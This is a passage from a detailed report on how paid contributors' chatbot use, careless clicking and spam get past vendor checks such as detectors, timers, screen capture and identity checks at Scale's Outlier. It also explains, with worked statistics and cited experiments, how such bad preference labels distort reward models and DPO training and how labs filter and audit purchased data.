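| Pangram | Texts from a benchmark for detectors | 0 of 200 | *Synthetic Sources?* |
| GPTZero | Texts from the same benchmark | 0 of 200 | *Synthetic Sources?* |
| GPTZero | Admissions essays, 2020 to 2022 | Virtually none | Isley and colleagues |
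| Binoculars | Non-native academic writing | 0.0% | Park and colleagues |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Non-native academic writing | 25.2% | Park and colleagues |
| RADAR | Non-native academic writing | 88.3% | Park and colleagues |
| Log-rank | Non-native academic writing | 100.0% | Park and colleagues |

A detector with few false alarms is useful only if it also catches AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, which used recent models, GPTZero and Pangram caught every AI-written text. But in the web study, Pangram 4 caught only about 71% of the AI-written texts in languages other than English, and the open detector that the researchers used for most of their work caught 36%. A vendor that buys answers in dozens of languages should expect to miss more AI text in some languages than in others.

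Contributors' submissions are also harder to judge than essays or web pages, partly because many are short and detectors need a certain length of text to be reliable. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin found a significant difference in false alarms between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. The 2025 review describes research in which detectors also did poorly when human and AI sentences alternated or when a person had edited the AI's sentences. A contributor who spends a few minutes rewriting a chatbot's draft is therefore more likely to escape detection than one who pastes it in unchanged.

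A detector doesn't help with ratings, because someone who clicks the answer a chatbot recommends leaves no text to examine.

Even a good detector will eventually flag honest work by a productive contributor. If it wrongly flags 1% of texts, a person who honestly writes 200 answers has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. The chance falls to 2% at the error rate Pangram 4 achieved on web pages, about one in 10,000. A vendor using a detector with a 1% error rate would need several flags, or other evidence, before banning anyone. The 200 texts in *Synthetic Sources?* are too few to distinguish between these error rates, because a detector with a 1% error rate would still make no mistakes on 200 texts about 13% of the time.

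Contributors also have a hard time defending themselves against an AI detector's result, because it consists only of a verdict and a probability. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, so a person can compare the two texts. With only a detector's result, a contributor who wrote every word has nothing specific to rebut, and the supervisor has no way to check the accusation.

### How many contributors use chatbots

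Errors in detecting chatbot use carry over into estimates of how common it is. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a detector to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a chatbot. The experiment was small, and its workers had less reason to hold back than people on a project that bans AI. But it shows how quickly chatbot use spread, since ChatGPT was only a few months old and Bulba was just getting started.

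More recent evidence from university admissions suggests that a ban alone does little to stop AI use. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of the applicants that Isley and colleagues studied submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. All of them had signed a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. Applicants aren't paid by the task, and the university did not screen their essays with detectors, so the figure can't be used to estimate AI use on Outlier. But applicants have a lot to lose if caught, and more than half still seem to have used AI.

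In September 2026, Cox reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three contractors who described the OpenAI projects worked for Scale's competitor Mercor, which said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. These anonymous accounts from a few people confirm that chatbot use was a familiar problem, but they don't show what share of contractors did it.

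Reviewers on those projects were told not to use GPTZero or any other detector, on the grounds that the tools were unreliable. They were supposed to look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI text and suspiciously fast work, and to judge the overall pattern. They were also told to keep their reasons to themselves so that contractors wouldn't learn what to hide.

That may have replaced a fairly accurate tool with less accurate people. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers how likely it was that an AI had written particular essays. The officers would have rated an AI-written essay as more suspicious than a human-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero classified about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written as something other than AI-written. A reviewer who banned people based on such weak impressions would ban many honest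 writers.

But unlike the admissions officers, OpenAI's reviewers can look at many submissions by the same person, and they may know how long each one took. If someone writes clumsy messages in the project's chat room and flawless essays in four minutes, that is a better reason for suspicion than any single text. The ban on detectors also makes more sense for short comments than for essays of 250 to 500 words, the length in the admissions study. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a contractor who doesn't know why they are suspected can't correct a mistake.

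### Timers, screen captures and identity checks

If a vendor can't tell who wrote a text by reading it, the vendor can try to monitor the writing as it happens. The simplest method is to time the task, which catches someone who submits a half-hour task after 40 seconds but not someone who pastes in an answer and waits 25 minutes before submitting it.

Timers also put pressure on honest people. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), an article in the Italian magazine IrpiMedia, summarizes a study of Outlier by DiPLab, which researches platform work, and Reversing.Works, which analyzes the software behind it. The study was based on 35 interviews with workers in Europe. Workers said that they usually had about 20 minutes for a task and that Outlier halved the pay if they took longer. They also had to grab tasks from a shared batch before others did, and earned nothing while they waited for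 new ones.

If a task takes 25 minutes to do carefully, such a rule halves a careful worker's pay but doesn't affect a hasty worker's. People who write slowly or work in a second language then have a strong reason to let a chatbot write the first draft. The interviewees aren't a random sample of Outlier's workforce, and the rules may differ between projects, but where the limit applies, it works against the other filters by making honest work less profitable.

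Outlier also records contributors' screens on some projects. According to an August 2026 notice described by Popular AI, the software takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. This can catch someone with a chatbot open in another tab, but not someone who uses one on a phone. The screenshots may also include private messages and notifications. Scale deletes screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. The tool does not use the webcam or microphone.

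Under the same notice, automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single picture. This rule is risky because the software checks so many pictures. A contributor who works 20 hours a week on monitored projects generates about 60,000 in 50 weeks. If the software misreads one picture in 100,000 as severe cheating, that contributor has about a 45% chance of a false alarm during the year. Scale has not published the real error rate. A human check before each suspension would prevent many of the mistakes.

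Identity checks are meant to detect a different problem, the use of an account by someone other than the person who opened it. Scale AI reserves the right to collect selfies and photos of identity documents at sign-up and at regular intervals, and to compute facial measurements from them. Its service provider Persona carries out such checks. They can expose someone who bought an account, but less easily an owner who rents one out and appears on camera when necessary. They do not detect spam submitted by the genuine owner.

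The policy mentions background checks only for contributors who opt in. It allows Scale to tell a client that Scale has confirmed a contributor's identity, which should reassure the client about who holds the account but not about who did a given task.

### The complaints about monitoring on Outlier

A vendor that relies more on monitoring people has to know more about them. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two went to the authority in Austria and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns an individual Outlier worker. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

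The complaints concern tracking by other companies' software while people work, repeated identity checks through Persona, and Scale's alleged failure to answer workers who asked for a copy of their own data. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that the analytics tool Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. The Dutch complaint is based on a recording of a worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to seven trackers, including ones from LinkedIn and Google. Other filings mention as many as 19 trackers.

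Scale rejected the complaints on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It pointed to contributors' consent and said it uses such tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. It also said contributors switch on the screen recorder themselves.

That defense is stronger for some of the tools than for others. Face checks have an obvious connection to fraud, and a keystroke record can show whether someone typed an answer or pasted it. It is much harder to see how an advertising tracker from LinkedIn or TikTok would help find spam, and Scale AI says in its own policy that it shares data with advertising networks to market its services. Detailed recordings may even weaken confidentiality, because if a recording includes the task on the screen, another company now has a copy of the client's prompts and the model's answers.

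The argument about consent is also weaker than it sounds, at least for the screen recorder. Scale's notice relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR and, as Popular AI points out, expressly does not rely on consent. This legal basis requires a company to weigh its needs against people's rights. Contributors who refuse to turn on the recorder can stay on Outlier but can't do paid work on the projects that require it, so those with no other project available earn nothing.

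No regulator had ruled on the complaints as of 3 November 2026, a week after noyb filed them, and noyb gave no date for a decision. It has asked the authorities to investigate and to consider fines. A ruling against the advertising trackers would probably have little effect on Scale's search for spam, but one against repeated face checks would matter more, because the checks are one of its few defenses against people who buy verified accounts. Scale already lets some contributors prove their identity another way in certain circumstances, so it might satisfy a regulator by offering everyone that choice.

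## What bad labels do to preference data and reward models

Spam and careless ratings that get past a vendor's checks reach the client lab mixed in with honest work. How much they harm a reward model depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they consistently favor the same kind of answer. If they do, the reward model learns that bias as if it were people's preference, whereas random errors largely cancel out when a lab has enough data.

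### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a reward, a number for how good the answer is, and converts the gap between two rewards into a probability. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the version that labs use for chatbots, in which r stands for the reward:

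P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1.10 gives the higher-reward answer a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.20 gives it 90%. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

During training, the formula turns the gap between the model's two scores into a predicted chance of the contributor's choice, and the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that chance. The penalty is 0.11 if the predicted chance was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore has a larger effect on the model than a wrong label on a close one.

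Over many similar pairs, the model learns the gap that best fits the contributors' choices. If 75% of them chose A, the gap is 1.10. The formula treats the other 25% as ordinary variation in human judgment and has no term for contributors who never read the answers.

### Random clicks

Suppose a share e of the labels comes from people who click at random, and a share P of honest raters prefers answer A. Half of the random clicks land on A, so A's share of all labels is (1 − e)P + e/2. If 75% of honest raters prefer A and 20% of the labels are random, A's share falls to 70%, and the estimated reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85.

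The lab also needs about 1.75 times as many labels to be equally certain that A is better. The lead over an even split has fallen from 25 percentage points to 20, and the number of labels required rises roughly with the square of that loss. The cost climbs steeply as random clicks become more common:

| Share of random labels | Observed preference for A | Estimated reward gap | Labels needed for the same certainty |
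|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.0 times |
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 70% | 0.85 | 1.75 times |
| 30% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.51 | 5 times |
| 80% | 55% | 0.20 | 33 times |

When a fifth of the labels are random, a lab that would have needed 100 honest labels needs 175, of which 140 are honest and 35 are random. The lab therefore pays for the 35 random labels and for 40 extra honest ones to outweigh them.

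However, with enough data, random clicking doesn't change which answer the reward model ranks higher. If more than half of honest raters prefer A to B, more than half of all labels will favor A too, no matter how many other raters click at random.

Random clicks distort large differences more than small ones. If 95% of honest raters prefer A, the true gap is 2.94, but 20% random labels reduce the estimate to 1.82, a loss of 38%, compared with 23% in the example above. With that share of random labels, no answer can win more than 90% of the labels, so the estimated gap cannot exceed 2.20 however bad the other answer is. A reward model trained on such data may not reliably separate a weak answer from a dangerous one.

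Some labeling habits that look systematic do no more harm than random clicking. If the platform shuffles the positions of the answers, a spammer who always picks the one on the left produces random labels, because the better answer is on the left only half the time.

### Shortcuts that favor one kind of answer

Shuffling the answers doesn't cancel out a habit of always picking the longer one, because length is a property of the answer itself. Suppose honest raters prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and spammers always choose the longer one. If spammers supply a share s of the labels, the shorter answer wins (1 − s) × 60% of them. Once s exceeds one sixth, that falls below half and the labels favor the longer answer.

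More data then makes the wrong result more likely. If spammers supply 20% of the labels, the longer answer wins 52% of all labels. With 100 labels, the shorter answer still often comes out ahead by chance. With 10,000, the longer answer almost certainly wins, and the lab has strong statistical evidence for the wrong conclusion.

The share of bad labels needed to reverse the majority preference depends on how much honest raters agree. If 75% of them prefer the shorter answer, spammers who always pick the longer one must supply more than a third of the labels to reverse the result. If 90% prefer it, they must supply more than 44%. Close questions are therefore the easiest to reverse, and many of the questions labs pay people to judge are close, since software can often settle the obvious ones.

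In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace how a small error in the rewards can become a large one in the chatbot. They suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to favor answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have not measured this effect, but their algebra applies to any error that consistently favors one kind of answer. If a share f of the labels shifts the preference by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, and collecting more labels does not remove the shift.

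When RLHF applies these rewards, it also penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting version. In an idealized version of this training, the odds of writing one answer instead of another change by a factor of exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this formula to the length example, assuming that the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer at the start and that λ is 0.1.

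| Labels | Labels favoring the shorter answer | Reward gap in its favor | Chance that the chatbot writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 20% random clicks | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 20% always the longer answer | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

The same number of spammers has almost no effect in one case and reverses the chatbot's behavior in the other. The result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1, the chatbot would reproduce the percentages in the labels. Real training also rarely reaches the ideal.

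Real preference data favor longer answers even without spam. In the data behind *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a reward model could get 58% of them right from length alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew of this kind. But two common corrections for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters had favored the longer answer.

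*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined several such features, including style and formatting, and found that the preference model's choice conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. It traced the biases partly to imbalances between chosen and rejected answers in the training data. Honest raters already tend to choose longer answers, so spammers who do the same would strengthen that tendency in the data, and a lab could easily mistake the result for human taste.

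Contributors who let a chatbot do their ratings also introduce directional error. If hundreds of them use the same chatbot, the reward model learns that chatbot's preferences, including its mistakes. Altered instructions would have a similar effect, because even careful contributors would follow them.

Even a large workforce can produce less reliable data than its size suggests, because raters may share habits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Those raters provide only as much independent information as about 48 unconnected people. The correlation is an assumption, since nobody has measured it among people who rate chatbot answers.

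### Pasted chatbot text in written answers

Text pasted from a chatbot does a third kind of harm when the lab uses it as a demonstration, because the model learns to imitate it without any comparison or reward.

Bad demonstrations don't cancel out the way random clicks do, because texts can't be averaged. If one in ten answers to a certain kind of question comes from another chatbot, a model that fits the data perfectly will answer such questions like that chatbot about a tenth of the time. Adding more data with the same mixture doesn't change that proportion.

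A model trained on answers pasted from another chatbot may pick up that chatbot's factual errors, stock phrases and habits of refusing certain requests. If a pasted answer mentions the company that built the chatbot, the model may learn to describe itself as that company's product. These errors also tend to repeat across contributors, because people who paste the same question into the same chatbot get similar answers.

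Text pasted from a chatbot isn't always worse than what a person would have written, and AI developers sometimes train on machine-written answers deliberately. The loss is greatest when a lab is paying for knowledge that chatbots lack. If a physicist is hired to solve a problem that current models get wrong and pastes in a chatbot's attempt, the new model learns the existing mistake instead of a solution it could have learned from, and the lab has paid an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself for almost nothing.

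The Scale documents that Inc. described mention reasoning written by ChatGPT, so this third kind of harm is the closest match to the reported spam in Bulba. RLHF can later repair some of this harm if honest raters compare answers like the copied ones with better answers and the reward model learns to score the copied kind lower.

### Experiments with damaged labels

Researchers test the effect of bad labels by reversing some of the labels in a set of comparisons. Random clicks are wrong only half the time, so reversing 10% of the labels has the same effect as replacing 20% with random clicks.

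Many of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, but it calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the chatbot is to write that answer than its starting version was.

In an early systematic test of wrong preference labels, three Google researchers trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts and to answer people helpfully (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*). They treated a larger model's scores as the truth and made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They then measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model beat its starting version. Below 30% wrong labels, each further 10 percentage points lowered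 the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting version more than half the time. It lost only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Gao and colleagues also tested three types of error and found that the amount of error mattered but the type did not. None of the three types was consistently biased in one direction, so this finding does not cover shortcuts such as picking the longer answer.

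Newer work compares models trained on noisy labels with models trained on clean ones, which is a harder standard. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) used 19,852 comparisons to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A separate reward model judged its answers to 2,000 prompts against those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. An equally good model would win 50% of the time. The model trained with plain DPO won 45.9% of the time when 10% of the labels were flipped, and 34.5% when 30% were flipped. A chatbot can therefore improve with noisy data and still be clearly worse than it would have been with clean data.

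Afsharrad and colleagues replaced labels with random ones, which closely resembles the effect of careless clicking, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answer pairs on which guessing scores about 50%.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench average | RewardBench, safety | RewardBench, difficult chat | RM-Bench average |
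|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 89.7% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 87.8% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 48.0% | 44.1% | 45.2% |

These results fit the calculation for random clicks. The reward model kept most of its accuracy with half the labels random, and its accuracy fell sooner on difficult chat pairs than on safety pairs, where the better answer is usually clearer. But accuracy is an average over test questions, so it doesn't show how much smaller the reward gaps became. Smaller gaps can give RLHF a weaker signal even when the reward model ranks answers correctly.

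The same researchers also shifted graded ratings, such as "slightly better", by one step up or down. This did almost no damage, and the RewardBench average was 84.6% even with every label shifted. They call this error systematic, but shifts up and down were equally likely, so the errors could average out, unlike those caused by a preference for long answers.

A larger dataset helps with random labeling errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the choice that the true rewards favored. These mismatches came from the formula, which produces many of them when two answers are close, rather than from cheating. The predicted relationship between scale and performance still held, though less tightly than with perfect labels. The researchers suspect that the noise takes more comparisons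 to average out.

No public study has measured what the Bulba spam did to a Google model. A direct test would require identifying the spam in the delivered data and comparing versions of the model trained with and without it. Only Google is likely to be able to run such a test.

The experiments on ratings give at best a rough idea of how large the effect might have been. If random clicks had made up 18% of the data Google received, that would equal about 9% flipped labels, and the small Qwen model's win rate fell by about four points with 10% flipped. But Inc. described written spam, not careless ratings, and the share that reached Google is unknown. Google also trained much larger models on data from many sources, which could have diluted the effect.

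### What filtering recovers

A lab can try to remove bad labels before training. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which the scoring model rated one answer clearly better. This helped when most of the errors were in close pairs, even though the best setting discarded more than half the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, since those errors are just as common among clear pairs as among close ones.

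A filter can instead flag labels that contradict another model's judgment. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets by training Llama3-8B on each cleaned version and scoring its answers with a separate reward model. The most dependable method removed a comparison when most of six existing reward models disagreed with its label. It was the only one that raised the average score on all four datasets.

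Other methods often lowered the average score, as eight of the 13 did on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. Reversing suspicious labels was usually worse than removing them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing the labels that the six models voted against raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the same labels cut it to 3.2.

Yeh and Li examined some of the suspicious comparisons and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Neither answer to such a prompt was worth learning from, so reversing the label couldn't help. Some of the labels were also correct to begin with.

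The benchmark measures only whether each method improved the resulting model. It cannot show how many good labels a method deleted, because nobody knows the correct label for every comparison. Even the best method sometimes failed when the researchers changed the training algorithm. With one alternative to DPO, it lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.9 to 4.3.

### Noise-tolerant training

Noise-tolerant training keeps all the data and changes how much the model trusts them. One early approach, rDPO, starts from an estimate of the share of flipped labels, ε. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the training penalty for each comparison is

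((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the reversed label) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the subtraction cancels the contribution of the flipped labels. At ε = 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed one a weight of −0.33. At ε = 0.45, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so small random variations in the data have large effects. The formula would divide by zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels are wrong half the time and a model can't learn anything from them.

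The correction requires a good estimate of ε. It adjusts every comparison in the same way, so it can reduce the average error but can't identify which labels are wrong. Newer methods try to identify them and give less weight to labels that conflict with the partly trained model's predictions. Luo and colleagues tested two of these methods, PLC-DPO and their own RW-DPO, against older variants. The table gives win rates against a model trained with plain DPO on the original labels.

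| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, which treats every label as somewhat uncertain | Not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, with the true flip rate | Not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

With the two newer methods, flipping up to 30% of the labels did no visible harm. Flipping 30% is equivalent to making 60% of the labels random clicks, far more than most vendors would deliver. But both methods also beat plain DPO on the original labels, so part of their advantage is unrelated to the added flips. They may be correcting errors already in the data or preventing the model from fitting the labels too closely.

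Both methods get these results without finding most of the bad labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. When 10% of the labels were wrong, about three in four of the labels it flagged were correct. These mistakes do little harm when a flag only reduces a label's weight, but the flags would be a poor basis for banning the people who supplied the labels.

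A single label also contains too little information for any method to tell reliably whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for someone who knows the true rewards and considers a correct label and a flipped one equally likely beforehand. For a pair with a reward gap of 1.10, that rate is 25%. A quarter of honest raters would choose the less popular answer for such a pair, so that choice doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

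Directional errors are harder to repair because they distort the model that is supposed to detect them. For example, a reward model that has already learned to favor long answers won't flag a wrong label that favors one. In computer simulations, Luo and colleagues linked some label flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the error in the learned rewards relative to the true ones. RW-DPO reduced the error from 0.67 to 0.53, compared with 0.17 for training on the correct labels. With random flips, it reduced the error more, from 0.63 to 0.38.

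In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present SelectiveRM, a method that compares ratings of answers with similar meanings and leaves out some of those that don't fit. It worked best when the share left out was close to the actual share of bad labels, which a lab would have to estimate. On a safety dataset with flipped labels, it cut the reward model's squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. Training a chatbot with the improved reward model raised its scores on three safety tests, in one case from 0.727 to 0.745.

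Those gains are relative to ordinary training on the same damaged data, so they don't show how much of the damage the method undid. SelectiveRM also assumes that good labels are more consistent with similar examples than bad ones are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if someone deliberately poisons the data with errors chosen to look consistent.

Knowing who supplied each label can help when the label alone is not enough. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that estimates each rater's reliability from pairs that several people judged. One of the paper's two datasets identified the raters, while the other gave only each rating's position in a list. The researchers warn that estimates from the second kind of data may be less precise. Rented accounts create a similar problem because, if two people take turns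 on one account, the method produces a single estimate for both instead of one for each person.

### Telling error from honest disagreement

All these methods treat unusual labels as suspicious, but people also disagree for good reasons. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. A lab should remove the noise and study the disagreement, but the two look the same in a table of ratings.

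Raters often disagree honestly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters had clearly different preferences on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where all raters had at most a slight preference. This makes published estimates of label noise hard to interpret, because an estimate that counts every departure from an expert's choice as an error will include honest disagreement. Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy labels in typical preference data at 20% to 40%, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20%.

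Automatic tools also have difficulty telling wrong labels from disagreement. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that finds suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 47.8% in SHP, a collection of human preferences. Many of the SHP flags probably mark close calls or differences in taste, since the dataset would be almost worthless if nearly half its labels were wrong.

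A filter that deletes honest minority views widens reward gaps, whereas random clicks shrink them. Suppose that 70% of people prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. If a filter removes half of the minority's labels, the gap rises to 1.54. If it removes all of them, every remaining label favors the blunt answer, and training keeps widening the gap. The chatbot then learns to be blunt with nearly everybody, including the 30% who prefer a gentle answer.

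Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change which prompts count as harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. People who rated similar prompts inconsistently also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

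Few of these inconsistent raters were obvious spammers. People who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and background characteristics did little to predict who would be. In a second dataset, the typical rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The first rater probably had no real preference, while the second may have found the answer balanced one day and evasive another.

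AI developers have handled this risk differently. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT team filtered workers by agreement, but Anthropic's researchers did not for their 2022 work on RLHF. Anthropic banned only a few people whose work was very poor and hoped that a larger, more varied set of judgments would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one. That choice is reasonable when most bad labels are random, because the main cost is buying more labels, but it is much riskier when many contributors take the same shortcut.

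Showing people the same pair again later helps separate honest dissent from random clicking. Someone with an unusual but stable opinion will usually make the same choice, while a random clicker will repeat it only half the time. A spammer who always picks the longer answer would pass this test. To catch the spammer, a lab needs pairs in which the shorter answer is plainly better, for example because the longer one contains an obvious mistake. An honest rater who likes detail will still reject the longer answer, but the spammer won't notice the mistake.

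## How client labs check data they buy

A client lab receives prompts, answers and ratings from its vendor, but usually not records of the tests that contributors failed or the bans that followed. The lab can still check the data by ordering a small pilot batch, having its own staff read samples of each delivery, paying several people to label the same item, sending identical tasks to two vendors, and training a small model on each new batch. These checks catch different problems, and some suit only ratings, so they would not suit the spam that Inc. described in Bulba, which was written work.

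### Pilot batches

In a pilot, the lab sends the vendor a few hundred tasks, reads nearly all the results and corrects its instructions before placing the main order. Many of the errors it finds come from misunderstanding, not cheating. OpenAI researchers worked this way for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models on people's choices between summaries. They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group from Upwork, Scale and another labeling service, Lionbridge.

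New workers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept workers who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices.

A lab has to keep checking data after the pilot, because a pilot tests only the people who work on it. A vendor has good reason to give the pilot to its best contributors, and it may add hundreds of others once the main order arrives. The 800 spammers the former queue manager remembered joined a team that was already working, so even a perfect pilot would not have revealed them to Google.

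### How many items to read

In an audit, the lab's own staff read a random sample of a delivery. If a share b of the delivery is bad, a sample of n items has a (1 − b)^n chance of containing no bad ones. An audit of 100 items therefore has a 0.6% chance of missing every bad item if 5% of the delivery is bad, but a 37% chance if 1% is bad.

| Share of the batch that is bad | Chance of missing every bad item, 100 read | 300 read | 1,000 read |
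|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If a lab checks 100 items and all are clean, it can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the batch is bad. A batch of 50,000 answers could still contain 1,500 bad ones.

These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every bad item. An auditor who recognizes only half of them will miss all the bad items 8% of the time when 5% of the batch is bad, and 61% of the time when 1% is bad. Expert answers also take a long time to check. If a physicist needs 15 minutes to check each physics answer, 100 answers take 25 hours and 300 take 75 hours.

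A lab can estimate how many errors its auditors overlook by having two of them read the same items separately. Suppose one finds 40 bad answers, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second auditor found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%, so the 30 bad answers the second auditor found are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 50. Together the two found 46, so they missed about four. This estimate is too low if both auditors overlook the same kind of error, as two non-specialists checking physics answers would.

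The choice of items matters as much as their number, because one spammer can supply hundreds of bad answers. If one contributor in 20 submits only spam, an auditor who reads ten answers from each of ten contributors has a 60% chance of missing every spammer. Reading one answer from each of 100 contributors cuts that chance to 0.6% for the same amount of reading. To do this, the lab needs a contributor ID on every item. It can then read all the other answers from anyone whose work looks suspicious.

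### What agreement can reveal

Audits are less useful for ratings, because a click doesn't show whether the worker was careful. A lab, like a vendor, can instead pay several people to label the same items and measure how often they agree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that workers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons and with the researchers on about 73%.

Suppose honest raters agree 73% of the time and 20% of all labels are random clicks. If two people rate the same pair, the chance that both labels are honest is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In the other 36% of cases, at least one label is random, so the labels match half the time. Overall agreement is 0.64 × 73% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 65%.

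With 100 pairs that two people have rated, a lab can easily overlook a fall of eight points, because chance alone typically moves the result by four or five. With 500 pairs, chance moves it by about two points, so the fall is easy to notice.

The lab also needs to know how often honest people would agree on that batch. In the 2020 study, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A result of 65% could come from honest people on a difficult batch or from a batch in which a fifth of the labels are random. To find out which, the lab can have people it trusts rate some of the same pairs. If they also agree only 65% of the time, difficulty probably explains the result.

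### How copied answers hide the problem

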